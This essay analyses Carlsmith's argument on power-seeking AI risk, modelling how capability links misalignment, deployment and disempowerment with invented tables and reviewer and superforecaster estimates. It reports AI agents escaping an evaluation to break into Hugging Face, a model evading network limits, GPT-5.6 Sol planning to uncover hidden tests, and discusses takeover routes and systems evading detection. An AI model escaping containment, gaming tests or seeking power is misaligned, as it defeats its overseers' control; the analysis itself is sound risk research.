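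The likelihood of premise 4 also depends on the number of developers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 developers can build a dangerous system and each has an independent 10% chance of deploying a misaligned one. The probability that at least one does is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%. It falls only to 65% if half of them adopt rules that reduce their own chance to zero, but to 18% if a law reduces everyone's chance to 1%. (The chances are unlikely to be fully independent, since developers may rely on the same alignment methods.) Fewer developers may be able to build the most capable systems, at least at first. With only two, each at 10%, the probability is 19%, so premise 4 could be less likely for those systems even if their developers are no more careful. Carlsmith expects the number of developers to grow over time unless people actively prevent it.

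On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed common rules that would make developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before they cross each new capability threshold, so that careful companies don't lose out commercially. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) describes the proposal, which would first require developers to show that they can monitor their systems well enough. It is still only a proposal, but if governments enforced something like it everywhere, the most capable systems might be less likely to reach deployment while misaligned.

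### Unintentional deployment

A system can gain real-world influence before anyone decides to release it. Carlsmith calls this *unintentional deployment* and gives the example of a system that breaks out of its training environment. His six premises don't cover cases where the misaligned systems don't even look attractive to deploy. But when premise 3 is true, unintentional deployment is another route to premise 4.

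In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber capability escaped from the evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not deployed the agents, so a decision not to release them would have made no difference. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the incident. A system in testing may therefore have weaker safeguards than a released one.

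EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI later concluded that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. If so, the probability of unintentional deployment rises with capability unless containment improves. OpenAI tried to improve containment after the July incident by pausing certain frontier training for two weeks, tightening its network controls and monitoring, and holding back some larger training runs for longer.

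Another breach followed in September, when a model in training got past network restrictions and gained limited internet access. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of OpenAI's account. OpenAI also built a system that can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of a command.

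OpenAI's employees also use models internally before or without a public release. According to the same summary, they can give these models access to the wider internet, company messages, code and internal infrastructure, which increases the risk. This may count as deployment by Carlsmith's definition, since the models have influence outside a test, though he recognises that the boundary isn't always sharp.

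In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state alleges the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside organisations, including METR, access to its internal models and systems.

The July and September incidents caused far less than a trillion dollars of damage, and the agents in July were trying to complete the task OpenAI had set them. The incidents show that the first step can happen without a decision to deploy, but they provide much less evidence about the other two. Because a rule that applied only to releases would miss this route, safety frameworks also need to cover development, as OpenAI's rule for Critical models does.

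### A deployment premise that falls with capability

The original three-band example assumed that premise 4 becomes more likely as capability rises. The table below instead assumes that restrictions on the strongest systems outweigh everything that makes them more tempting to deploy and more destructive. The probability of premise 4 falls from 80% in the low band to 35% in the high band but still averages 65%. Everything else is the same as before.

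| Capability band | Weight | Premise 3 | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.122 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.825 | 0.202 |
| Weighted average | | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.097 |

The joint probability is now 9.7%, down from 16.5% in the original example. Multiplying the three averages still gives 10.4%, which is now slightly too high instead of much too low. With Carlsmith's figures for the other premises, the correct total is 4.8%, while multiplying the averages gives 5.1%.

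Misalignment and disempowerment are still strongly linked in this example. If premise 4 had a probability of 65% in every band, that link alone would raise the joint probability to 13.1%. The falling probability of premise 4 offsets this increase because premise 4 is less likely in the bands where the other two are more likely. A slightly gentler fall, with probabilities of about 77%, 61% and 41%, would make the joint probability equal to the product of the averages. Someone who checked only the joint probability might then conclude that capability had no effect, even though it changed the probability of every premise.

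In the chain-rule calculation, granting premise 3 raises the weight of the high band from 20% to 35%. Granting premise 4 lowers it again to 21%, because a trillion dollars of damage is evidence that the systems were weak enough for someone to deploy them. Conditional on all the premises before it, premise 4 has a probability of 57.5%. Premise 5 has a conditional probability of 42%, slightly above its average of 40%.

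Unintentional deployment can restore the positive link. Suppose the falling figures count only systems that someone chose to deploy, and that escapes could also make premise 4 true, with a probability of 2% in the low band, 10% in the middle band and 40% in the high band. If the two routes are independent, the probability of premise 4 in the high band becomes $1 - 0.65 \times 0.60$, or 61%. It becomes 80% in the low band and 64% in the middle band. The probability of premise 4 still falls with capability, but less steeply. The joint probability rises to 12.9%, which is higher than the product of the averages, 11.5%.

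A steady fall is hard to reconcile with the events of 2026. OpenAI made its most capable model widely available soon after rating it Critical, and stronger systems can do more damage once they are in use. Premise 4 seems more likely to rise at first and then fall, if restrictions eventually become strict enough to keep many of the strongest systems out of use. The three steps could produce such a pattern as follows, again with invented numbers:

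| Capability band | Someone deploys a misaligned system | It meets inputs on which it seeks power | Damage exceeds $1 trillion | Premise 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Middle | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| High | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.63 |

Premise 4 still averages about 65%, and the joint probability of premises 3 to 5 is 13.6%. Multiplying the averages therefore underestimates the joint probability by 3.2 percentage points, about half the error in the original example. Most of that error comes from the link between misalignment and disempowerment, because premise 4 is only slightly more likely in the high band than in the low one.

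## Capability and the disempowerment premise

Misaligned systems that have done a trillion dollars of damage may still be far too weak to disempower humanity. Capability probably matters more to premise 5 than to the premises about misalignment and deployment. A system that passes the threshold only because of its hacking ability may have no way of defeating an army, while a much stronger one could outclass whole governments and companies. The probability of premise 5 could therefore be a few per cent just above the threshold and close to 100% far above it.

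### From seeking power to getting it

Carlsmith lists eleven factors that could decide whether a misaligned system gains the power it seeks, partly to show that even very capable systems may face serious constraints. The superhuman hacker, for example, could steal money, break into data centres and use them to run more copies of itself. Acquiring new skills might be harder, because training a better version could cost more than the original training. It would probably need laboratories, materials and workers to develop weapons, and a large building project is hard to hide. Its hacking would also have to beat the defences of its own time, not those of 2021.

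Better planning and persuasion would remove some of these obstacles. The system could operate behind a shell company, and it could pay people to work for it, threaten them, or convince them that its cause was good. Carlsmith also thinks a misaligned system could control automated factories, drones and power grids more easily than ones that need human labour, and there may be many more automated ones by the time APS systems exist.

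If a takeover requires success at several tasks, as it may, its probability can rise faster than the chance of success at any one of them. Suppose a system has to raise money, stay hidden, build what it needs and then withstand the human response. With an independent 50% chance at each, it succeeds at all four about 6% of the time. With a 90% chance at each, it succeeds about 66% of the time. The rise would be smaller if a system that was strong in one area could do without the others. For instance, it might gain most of its power peacefully by selling things people want.

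### Attackers and defenders

*Absolute capability* is what a system can do, measured against a fixed standard such as human performance in 2021. *Relative capability* is how a system's abilities compare with those of whoever opposes it. Both affect the outcome, but Carlsmith's threshold refers only to absolute capability.

Carlsmith defined "advanced" relative to today's world. Ben Garfinkel, answering Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, suggested a neater definition, under which an APS system can accurately predict that certain actions would probably give it significant, lasting power over its users. A system could meet that standard only if it could overcome its users' defences. Carlsmith replied that his own definition was meant to leave room for futures in which everyone has strengthened their defences so much that APS systems gain little power. Garfinkel's definition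 would make premise 1 less likely and premise 5 more likely, because it moves some of the difficulty of gaining power into the threshold. Under Carlsmith's definition, a system can be far above the threshold and still weaker than its opponents.

Let $A$ be the capability of the misaligned systems and $D$ that of the people and AI systems resisting them. If premise 5 depends on the gap $A - D$, its link to absolute capability depends on

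$$\mathrm{Cov}(A,\, A - D) = \sigma_A^2 - \rho\,\sigma_A\,\sigma_D$$

where $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_D$ are the standard deviations of $A$ and $D$ across futures and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. If defences were the same in every future, this would be $\sigma_A^2$. If attackers and defenders vary equally, it is $(1-\rho)\,\sigma_A^2$, so a correlation of 0.9 leaves only a tenth. With a perfect correlation nothing is left, and a higher level of capability doesn't make disempowerment any more likely.

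Premises 4 and 5 would still be somewhat coupled, though. Premise 4 probably depends on the gap too, since good defences limit damage as well as prevent takeovers, and this would make the gap a common cause of both premises. If capability and defences vary equally and have a correlation of 0.9, the gap's variance is a fifth of $\sigma_A^2$. That is far less than with fixed defences, but twice the covariance that remains if only premise 5 depends on the gap.

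Whether misaligned systems could disempower humanity depends heavily on how well defenders keep up. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021), in his answers to the *Alignment report reviewer questions*, expects them to do well. He argues that APS systems will appear in a world already full of advanced AI, and that misaligned systems will hold each other in check as states and companies do now. His examples are China and Amazon, which are both powerful and have goals that many people don't share. He expects specialised AI to defend computer networks, and thinks it would be fairly easy to direct one AI system to fight another. As a last resort, he suggests, the US Navy could intercept shipments of computing hardware. He gives premise 5 a probability of 20%, half of Carlsmith's figure, though he mostly counts only disempowerment that would be catastrophic.

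Carlsmith replies that competition among AI systems helps humans only if humans can still compete. Chimpanzees have no say in the world's future even though no single person rules it. He imagines equally powerful AI systems that each try to maximise clicks on a different website. They might keep one another in check indefinitely while humans have no influence. To stay competitive, humans would need either aligned APS systems that can match the misaligned ones or enough other advantages, such as weaker AI tools, control over computing power and existing armies. He thinks those other advantages would work only temporarily, if at all, because the misaligned systems would probably keep improving.

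Premise 3 also widens the gap at any given level of capability. Aschenbrenner finds it implausible that many different AI systems would all fail in the same way. Carlsmith sees an obvious way this could happen. If nobody has worked out how to align APS systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. The defenders' best AI would then be untrustworthy too. Premises 3 and 5 are therefore linked even for someone who knows exactly how capable the systems are.

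Even if alignment is possible, it may slow developers down. Suppose aligned systems are always six months behind the best misaligned ones. The misaligned systems' time horizon is then 1.8 times as long if horizons double every seven months, 2.8 times if they double every four months, and 4.1 times if they double every 89 days. The same delay produces a larger gap when progress is fast, so futures with very capable attackers may also be the ones where defenders are furthest behind. That would undo much of the weakening calculated above. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that someone with a realistic lead, possibly a misaligned AI, could turn it into a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough power to take over the world even if everyone else resisted.

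The philosopher Ben Levinstein, another reviewer, wanted more attention to the balance between aligned and misaligned AI, and to advantages humans may have besides intelligence. He also raised the possibility that people hand power over voluntarily. They have more reason to do so if the systems are very capable, and a system that already runs a country's weapons or a company's network security needs less capability to seize the rest. It isn't always clear whether a voluntary handover would satisfy premise 5. In his replies to Garfinkel, Carlsmith calls it an edge case when AI gains power through a series of voluntary trades that most people would have rejected on reflection.

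Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, thinks ordinary defences would be useless against AI above some level of absolute capability. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argues that a system with a deep enough understanding of proteins could design microscopic machines that spread unnoticed into every human body and then kill everyone at once. It could earn money online and hire people to do the laboratory work without meeting them. Carlsmith answers that such scenarios are harder to construct without nanotechnology, biotechnology or unlimited hacking. Soares thinks such technologies are easily enough for his argument. If he is right, premise 5 again depends on absolute capability once systems reach that level, unless the defenders' AI reaches it first and finds a countermeasure.

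### The narrow band of correctable disasters

Soares also suspects that the range of capability between being able to do a trillion dollars of damage and being able to kill everyone is narrow, or at least hard to land in. He expects AI capabilities to grow quickly, and small improvements in the quality of thinking to make a large difference to what it can achieve. He says that a million hours of work by six-year-olds might be useless for a task where a million hours by fourteen-year-olds might be useful, and that AI could cross the equivalent range in a weekend.

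Premise 4 covers disasters that humans contain as well as takeovers that succeed at the first attempt, since a takeover also does more than a trillion dollars of damage. Premise 5 follows almost automatically from premise 4 if the band is so narrow that nearly all high-impact failures are takeovers, but if the band is wide, most failures give humans a chance to recover.

Carlsmith replies sympathetically that he has been thinking about revising his 40% figure for premise 5 to reflect "greater correlation" between futures with a trillion dollars of damage and futures with full disempowerment. He makes a similar remark to Aschenbrenner, who hoped that a frightening near miss would lead to a moratorium. Carlsmith says that the range of AI capability sufficient to frighten the world that badly but not to win "might be a narrow band". These replies are the best evidence that his 40% did not take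 full account of what premise 4 implies. He never published a new figure, so we can't tell how far he would have moved it.

Carlsmith is less convinced that abilities generally arrive in sharp jumps. The first aeroplanes of 1903 flew only hundreds of feet, and it took time to reach the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic. A nanotechnology design that was almost good enough might likewise do some impressive things. Soares agrees, but says that getting 90% of the way to a design that could save the world doesn't save 90% of the world. Carlsmith finds it plausible that one model could think much better than another a tenth of its size. Even so, he expects developers to spend years working with APS systems and learning from their failures.

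Soares gives premise 5 a probability of 95% and Carlsmith gives it 40%, partly because they are considering different systems. Soares doesn't use Carlsmith's definition of an APS system and instead has in mind systems that can think deeply enough to reach the most dangerous technologies. He admits that this substitution may affect his answer. His threshold is higher and could exclude much of the capability range in which humans can still recover.

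To see how much the width of the band could matter, suppose it spans three doublings of the time horizon. Nobody has measured its width, and time horizons may be a poor guide to the ability to overpower humans. At doubling times of 89 days, four months and seven months, the best systems would cross the band in about 9, 12 and 21 months. Suppose also that each month in the band carries a 5% chance of a correctable disaster, and that a quarter of these disasters still lead to disempowerment later. If the systems cross the band without such a disaster, there is a 50% chance of a direct takeover and a 50% chance of no high-impact failure.

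| Doubling time | Time in the band | Correctable disaster | Premise 4 | Premise 5 given premise 4 | Both premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 9 months | 37% | 68% | 60% | 41% |
| 4 months | 12 months | 46% | 73% | 53% | 39% |
| 7 months | 21 months | 66% | 83% | 40% | 34% |

The probability of premise 5 is 40% at the slowest rate of progress, which happens to match Carlsmith's estimate, and 60% at the fastest. The probability that premises 4 and 5 both hold rises only from 34% to 41%, because faster progress leaves less time for correctable disasters and so makes premise 4 less likely. Someone persuaded by Soares who raises the probability of premise 5 without reconsidering premise 4 would therefore overstate the effect.

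Improving defences would keep systems in the band for longer. If the attackers' capability doubles every four months and the defenders' every six, the ratio between them doubles once a year. Three doublings of that ratio would then take three years, instead of the one year they would take if the defenders did not improve. If both improve at the same rate, the attackers never leave the band, however capable they become.

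### What a high-impact failure reveals about capability

If AI systems seek power and do a trillion dollars of damage, they are probably strong, because weak systems rarely manage that much. But the damage is also some evidence that they are weak. Carlsmith expects stronger systems to be better at avoiding detection, so a stronger system might have waited undetected until it could win.

The two inferences rest on different evidence. If premise 4 is true, the damage happens, but humans may or may not contain it. Someone who reads about the disaster in the newspaper the next morning also knows that it was not an immediate takeover. The table below splits premise 4 in the original three-band example into damage that humans contain and damage that they don't, again with invented numbers.

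| Capability band | Weight after premises 1–3 | Disaster that humans contain at first | Immediate takeover | Premise 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Middle | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| High | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Granting premise 4 raises the weight of the high band from 35% to 46%, as before. Learning that humans have contained the disaster lowers it to 22%. Suppose the probability that a contained disaster still leads to disempowerment later is 11% in the low band, 23% in the middle band and 34% in the high band. These values keep premise 5 at its original probability in each band. The probability of premise 5 is then 57% given premise 4, but 21% given a contained disaster.

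Anyone who pictures premise 4 as a terrible event that governments are responding to will therefore give premise 5 too low a probability. Carlsmith may have pictured it this way when he explained his 40% by saying that the world might get "its act together at that point". That phrase fits a disaster that leaves humans in charge, but not a takeover, which equally satisfies premise 4.

The inference from premise 4 to a strong system works only if capability is the limiting factor in how much damage AI can do. If many weak systems together caused the damage, premise 4 would be better evidence that people use AI widely than that any one system is very capable.

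Inferring that a system is weak because it does damage openly assumes that the system can judge its chances and that its goals extend far enough into the future to make waiting worthwhile. A capable system with short-term goals might do its damage openly, and one with long-term goals might stop waiting when circumstances change. In Carlsmith's example, other misaligned systems disrupt civilisation so badly that continued cooperation no longer benefits the system.

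In a footnote to section 6.2, he considers an extreme case of this inference. To want power as a means to its goals, a system has to understand how power would help it. Understanding what will happen if humans catch it may take much the same strategic awareness. If both kinds of understanding develop together, the period in which AI systems openly seek power and fail could be very short or never happen, even if capabilities grow gradually. Correctable disasters would then be rare for a reason unrelated to doubling times, and slow progress would be less reassuring than it is in the calculation above.

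Evidence from recent models gives this idea only limited support. GPT-5.6 Sol planned a way to uncover METR's hidden tests but could not keep METR from noticing, which suggests a gap between the ability to scheme and the ability to do so undetected. However, evaluators can only report the schemes they detect, and cheating on a test takes much less strategic awareness than trying to gain lasting power would.

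Carlsmith regards early misbehaviour as evidence about how well the usual alignment methods work. If a weak system trained with those methods causes a disaster, stronger systems trained the same way may also be misaligned, and may not have failed yet only because they are better at choosing when to act. The system that caused the disaster is less likely to take over because it is weak, but the probability of premise 5 may fall by much less.

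### Warning shots and society's response

Carlsmith expects serious but contained failures to set off what he calls *corrective feedback loops*. Companies might recall products, governments might pass laws and sign treaties, and a bad enough scare might lead to worldwide bans that would otherwise be out of the question. He notes that countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power after accidents, that nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950, and that people have largely avoided human cloning.

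Aschenbrenner thinks society is, if anything, far too cautious about new technology. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States suspended the Johnson & Johnson vaccine over extremely rare side effects. No country deliberately infected volunteers in 2020 to speed up vaccine development, even though doing so could have given it an advantage over its rivals.

Soares draws the opposite lesson from the same pandemic. He calls it a ten-trillion-dollar warning shot about biological risks and predicts that the world will squander it. He expects no worldwide end to gain-of-function research, in which scientists give pathogens new abilities, such as spreading more easily. He says that only a handful of academics defend that research, while AI has enormous business interests behind it.

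Carlsmith finds this example fairly compelling, but points out that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island provoked strong reactions although they were much smaller disasters. He imagines an AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people with a biological weapon. Humans regain control only by turning off the internet and destroying large numbers of computers. After that, he expects research bans, and even threats to bomb any country that builds a big enough computing cluster. Soares agrees that such an event might change people's minds, but doesn't expect it to happen, because the AI would have to be capable of killing 50 million people but not everyone. So their disagreement about how society would respond is partly about how wide that band of capability is.

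A strong response can still miss the cause. Carlsmith warns that if developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. People then no longer see the misbehaviour, and might conclude that the earlier failures happened because the system wasn't intelligent enough. Others may understand the danger but carry on because their competitors do. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, yet in 2021 Carlsmith still described the problem as unsolved and getting worse. The AI incidents of 2026 were far smaller, but OpenAI's response to the first breach did not prevent another breach two months later.

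It is therefore not enough to contain one disaster. Suppose that after each contained disaster, society removes the underlying cause with probability $f$. Otherwise another high-impact failure follows, which is a takeover with probability $t$ and another contained disaster the rest of the time. The probability $P$ that humans eventually lose control then satisfies

$$P = (1-f)\,[\,t + (1-t)\,P\,], \qquad \text{so} \qquad P = \frac{(1-f)\,t}{1 - (1-f)(1-t)}$$

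If 30% of these further failures are takeovers, $P$ is 7% when society has an 80% chance of removing the cause each time, 23% when the chance is 50%, and 55% when it is 20%. These figures count later failures as part of the same power-seeking and ignore the 2070 deadline, which limits how many failures there can be. If the systems improve faster than the defences between disasters, the share of failures that are takeovers ($t$) will keep rising and the true figures will be higher.

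Carlsmith also briefly considers a future in which humans share power with misaligned systems that they can't remove, perhaps because the systems have made too many copies of themselves. Premise 5 would be false for as long as this arrangement lasted. He doubts that it would be stable, since systems with long-term goals would still have reasons and opportunities to gain more power.

Fast progress leaves people less time to respond to early failures and shortens the time systems spend in the band. Both effects make premise 5 more likely in futures where AI becomes very capable by 2070.

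Tighter controls could also stop AI from becoming that capable. If governments banned stronger systems after a contained disaster and enforced the ban, capability would stay near a level at which humans had already won. Premise 4 would be true, and premise 5 would be less likely as a result. A model that gives each future one fixed level of capability leaves this out, because the level that matters for premise 5 would depend on how people had reacted to the failures in premise 4.

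## What published estimates show about coupling

One person's six probabilities are compatible with several views of how capability links the premises. Estimates from many people let us check whether those who think misalignment is likely also think harmful deployment and disempowerment are likely. But these estimates are opinions, and opinions can be correlated for reasons unrelated to AI.

### The reviewers of Carlsmith's report

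Twelve reviewers gave probabilities for Carlsmith's premises. The table shows the ten who gave a separate figure for each of premises 3, 4 and 5. Four of them have not been mentioned before: Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who forecast AI progress; Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks; and the philosopher Christian Tarsney. The last column is the product of each reviewer's three figures.

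| Reviewer | Premise 3 | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 40% | 65% | 20% | 5.2% |
| Garfinkel | 15% | 50% | 30% | 2.3% |
| Kokotajlo | 75% | 90% | 95% | 64% |
| Levinstein | 65% | 80% | 50% | 26% |
| Lifland | 75% | 90% | 80% | 54% |
| Nanda | 70% | 63% | 64% | 28% |
| Tarsney | 50% | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Thorstad | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 0.00015% |
| Wallace | 30% | 95% | 75% | 21% |
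| Anonymous 1 | 80% | 10% | 90% | 7.2% |
| *Carlsmith* | *40%* | *65%* | *40%* | *10.4%* |

Soares is missing because he gave 95% to premises 2 and 3 combined and 95% to premises 4 to 6 combined. A second anonymous reviewer gave no figure for premise 3.

In June 2023, a LessWrong user calculated the correlation between the reviewers' answers for each pair of the six premises. The correlation was positive for 13 of the 15 pairs, meaning that reviewers who gave one premise a higher probability tended to give the other a higher probability too. The user took this to illustrate the more general claim that people who estimate probabilities in stages almost always underestimate how correlated the stages are.

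If the signs of the 15 correlations were independent coin flips, the chance of at least 13 being positive would be 0.4%. The user gives this figure but says it deserves almost no trust. The correlations all come from the same six columns of answers, so they aren't independent, and a result that is unlikely by chance can still be due to chance. The user also wonders whether the calculation would have appeared in the post if it had come out the other way.

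Two choices about the data also affect the correlations. The user split Soares's combined figures into equal parts, which makes him almost certain of each of premises 2 to 6 and so adds agreement between premises that he never estimated separately. The user also correlated log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, rather than probabilities. Log-odds stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, which puts Thorstad's 0.1% and 0.5% very far from everyone else's answers. Without Soares and Thorstad, 11 of the 15 correlations are positive instead of 13, and the correlation between premises 3 and 5 drops from 0.93 to 0.68.

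Using plain probabilities, the correlations among the three premises that matter most here are as follows:

| Pair of premises | Nine reviewers (without Thorstad) | Also without Anonymous 1 | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | −0.05 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

Reviewers who expect alignment to be hard also tend to expect disempowerment, whichever of these people we include. The other two correlations are of little use, since dropping one person raises the correlation between premises 4 and 5 from 0.12 to 0.68.

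Even the correlation of 0.68 between premises 3 and 5 is very imprecise. The usual approximation for a sample of nine gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.93, assuming that the reviewers were independent and their answers roughly normally distributed. The reviewers weren't fully independent, because they had all read Carlsmith's report, which included his own estimates. Aschenbrenner's figures for premises 2, 3 and 4 are identical to Carlsmith's.

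### What agreement across the premises can mean

Reviewers' answers could be correlated even if the premises are independent and capability affects none of them, because gloomy reviewers may give high figures throughout and cheerful ones low figures. *Against a General Factor of Doom*, from the research group AI Impacts, discusses this possibility. It reports no obvious correlation in several random pairs of doom-related questions from a survey of machine-learning researchers. But its author doubts that those researchers tell us much about people who work on AI safety, who are more like Carlsmith's reviewers.

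Reviewers may also apply the same general belief to several premises. The LessWrong user suggests that someone who expects sudden jumps in many areas will expect alignment methods to fail suddenly and AI systems to gain power too quickly for anyone to stop them. That would link premises 3 and 5. Similarly, someone who thinks society is bad at resisting strong incentives will give high figures for premises 2 and 4. The belief in sudden jumps is partly a belief about capability, since it implies that AI systems won't stay just above the threshold for long. We can't tell from the reviewers' numbers whether they reflect this belief or general pessimism.

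Strong coupling can even make estimates for different premises negatively correlated across reviewers. Suppose two people agree with the original three-band example about capability, deployment and disempowerment. The first also agrees that misalignment averages 40% and becomes more likely as capability rises, but the second thinks it is 90% likely in every band. For the second person, granting premise 3 is therefore no evidence of high capability. If both update correctly after granting premise 4 as well, the first will give premise 5 a probability of 57% and the second 46%. The second person is thus more pessimistic about alignment but less pessimistic about disempowerment.

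Anonymous 1 may be a real case of something similar. This reviewer gave premise 4 only 10%, mainly because warning shots and the corrections that follow them should prevent high-impact failures, but gave premise 5 90%. These estimates make sense together if the reviewer thought that a disaster that got past those corrections would probably be unstoppable. Careful conditioning often produces a low estimate followed by a high one, and this pattern lowers the correlation between premises 4 and 5.

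For these reasons, the 0.68 doesn't show that capability links misalignment to disempowerment in the world, or that any reviewer failed to update.

Disagreement between reviewers does create one real link between the premises for a reader who doesn't know which reviewers to trust. Suppose the reader gives nine reviewers (all but Thorstad) equal weight. Their average for premise 5 is 62%. If premise 3 turns out to be true, the reader shifts weight toward reviewers who gave it a higher probability. For example, Garfinkel's weight falls from 11% to 3% and Lifland's rises from 11% to 15%. The average for premise 5 then rises to 68%, and it stays at 68% if premise 4 is granted as well.

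The reviewers play the same role here as the capability bands in the earlier example. Multiplying the three averages gives 22.2%, while averaging the reviewers' own products gives 24.3%. The gap is small because premise 4 correlates so little with the other two. The LessWrong user thinks this kind of updating is what people mainly miss when they multiply stages. We usually estimate the risk from AI because someone else thinks it is high, and each stage that comes true is evidence that the other person understands the risk better, even if we don't know where our own view is wrong.

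### Merging the premises

Another way to look for missing updates is to ask the same person to estimate fewer, larger steps, as Carlsmith did in the three-premise appendix to his report. The appendix also restates the argument in terms of catastrophe not happening, in case the wording affects people's answers. Carlsmith still defends the longer version in a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, his announcement of the report, because an argument that isn't broken up can make it hard to see how many things have to go wrong.

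| | Three premises | Six premises |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives and misalignment | 35% | 32% |
| Deployment, disempowerment and catastrophe | 20% | 24.7% |
| Total | 4.6% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's total fell slightly when he merged the steps. If he had failed to update, merging them should have raised it. This is only weak evidence that he did update, because he was aiming for consistency between the two versions.

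### The superforecasters

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records of prediction, to estimate how likely Carlsmith's premises were to be true. They first worked alone, then discussed their forecasts on a shared platform and revised them. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). The figures below are the medians from the last round, in May 2023.

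| | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Misalignment | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Deployment | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall figure they gave | 5% | 1% |

As a group, the superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much more optimistic about the last three. So their disagreement with him doesn't come from one general attitude that moves every answer in the same direction.

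The forecasters' median overall estimate of 1% is about five times the product of their median answers to the premises. The gap could reflect a missing update, if they estimated the whole scenario directly and saw connections they had missed when taking the premises one by one. But it can also arise when every forecaster is consistent, because the product of the medians doesn't have to equal the median of the products. Suppose three people estimate two premises. One says 10% and 90%, one says 90% and 10%, and one says 10% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%. The three people's own products are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%. The gap appears even though each person is consistent and the answers to the two premises are negatively correlated.

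In its survey, Good Judgment described the multiple-stage worry and asked each forecaster whether their multiplied estimate differed from the one they would have given directly, and in which direction. The answers would help to tell these explanations apart, but Carlsmith's post quotes the question without summarising them.

The superforecasters' other estimates bear more directly on capability. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, compared with 80% for APS systems. If any AGI would also count as an APS system, then AGI hasn't arrived by 2070 in about half the futures where APS systems are feasible by then. Taken at face value, the estimates imply a great deal of variation in capability above the threshold. Carlsmith notes that the two figures are compatible because the definitions differ, but he questions whether the difference justifies such a large gap.

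That might help explain their 5% for premise 5. If half the futures above the threshold contain nothing as capable as AGI, many trillion-dollar disasters could come from systems that humans can still defeat. But granting premises 3 and 4 should make the more capable half more likely, which is hard to reconcile with 5% unless they thought humans would usually win in those futures too. They also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, conditional on AGI by 2070. Multiplying that by their 40% for AGI gives 2.4%, which is twelve times the product of the six medians, although it covers an extra 130 years.

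One of the superforecasters with AI expertise gave two sets of forecasts because "strategic awareness", which is part of the threshold, could be read in two ways. Carlsmith averaged the two sets for the public spreadsheet.

He hasn't moved far towards the group's numbers, mainly because the written arguments didn't persuade him. He is least inclined to defer on premise 6, which he sees as largely a question of ethics.

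### Drawing each premise at random

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* gives a headline figure of 1.6%, but for a slightly different question. Its author, who posts as Froolow and has a background in health economics, wrote it for a contest run by the grant-maker FTX Future Fund. The idea of "dissolving" comes from a 2018 paper in which Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord asked why we see no aliens. They argued that the *average* number of civilisations can be large even if there are probably none, because a few of the possible numbers are enormous.

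Froolow surveyed 42 readers of websites where people discuss AI risk. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises but dropped the 2070 deadline. They also left out feasibility, because they assumed that someone invents AGI. Froolow added a question about the probability that nobody deliberately tasks the AGI with something catastrophic, which kept misuse separate from loss of control.

Froolow then used a spreadsheet to pick a respondent at random separately for each of the six questions, multiply the six answers together, and repeat this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and a few were above 50%. Froolow summarised them by converting each product to odds, taking the geometric mean (the 5,000th root of all the odds multiplied together) and converting the result back to a probability, which gave 1.6%. The ordinary average was about 9.7%.

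Froolow's explanation of the skew is correct but incomplete. In a product of six probabilities, one very low answer makes the result tiny, and high answers can't make up for it because even multiplying by 100% leaves the result unchanged.

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. Several readers objected that its 1.6% estimate is not a probability anyone should bet on. One pointed out that the risk was above 35% in 7.6% of the runs. If the runs represent worlds we might be in, those alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall risk, which is more than 1.6%.

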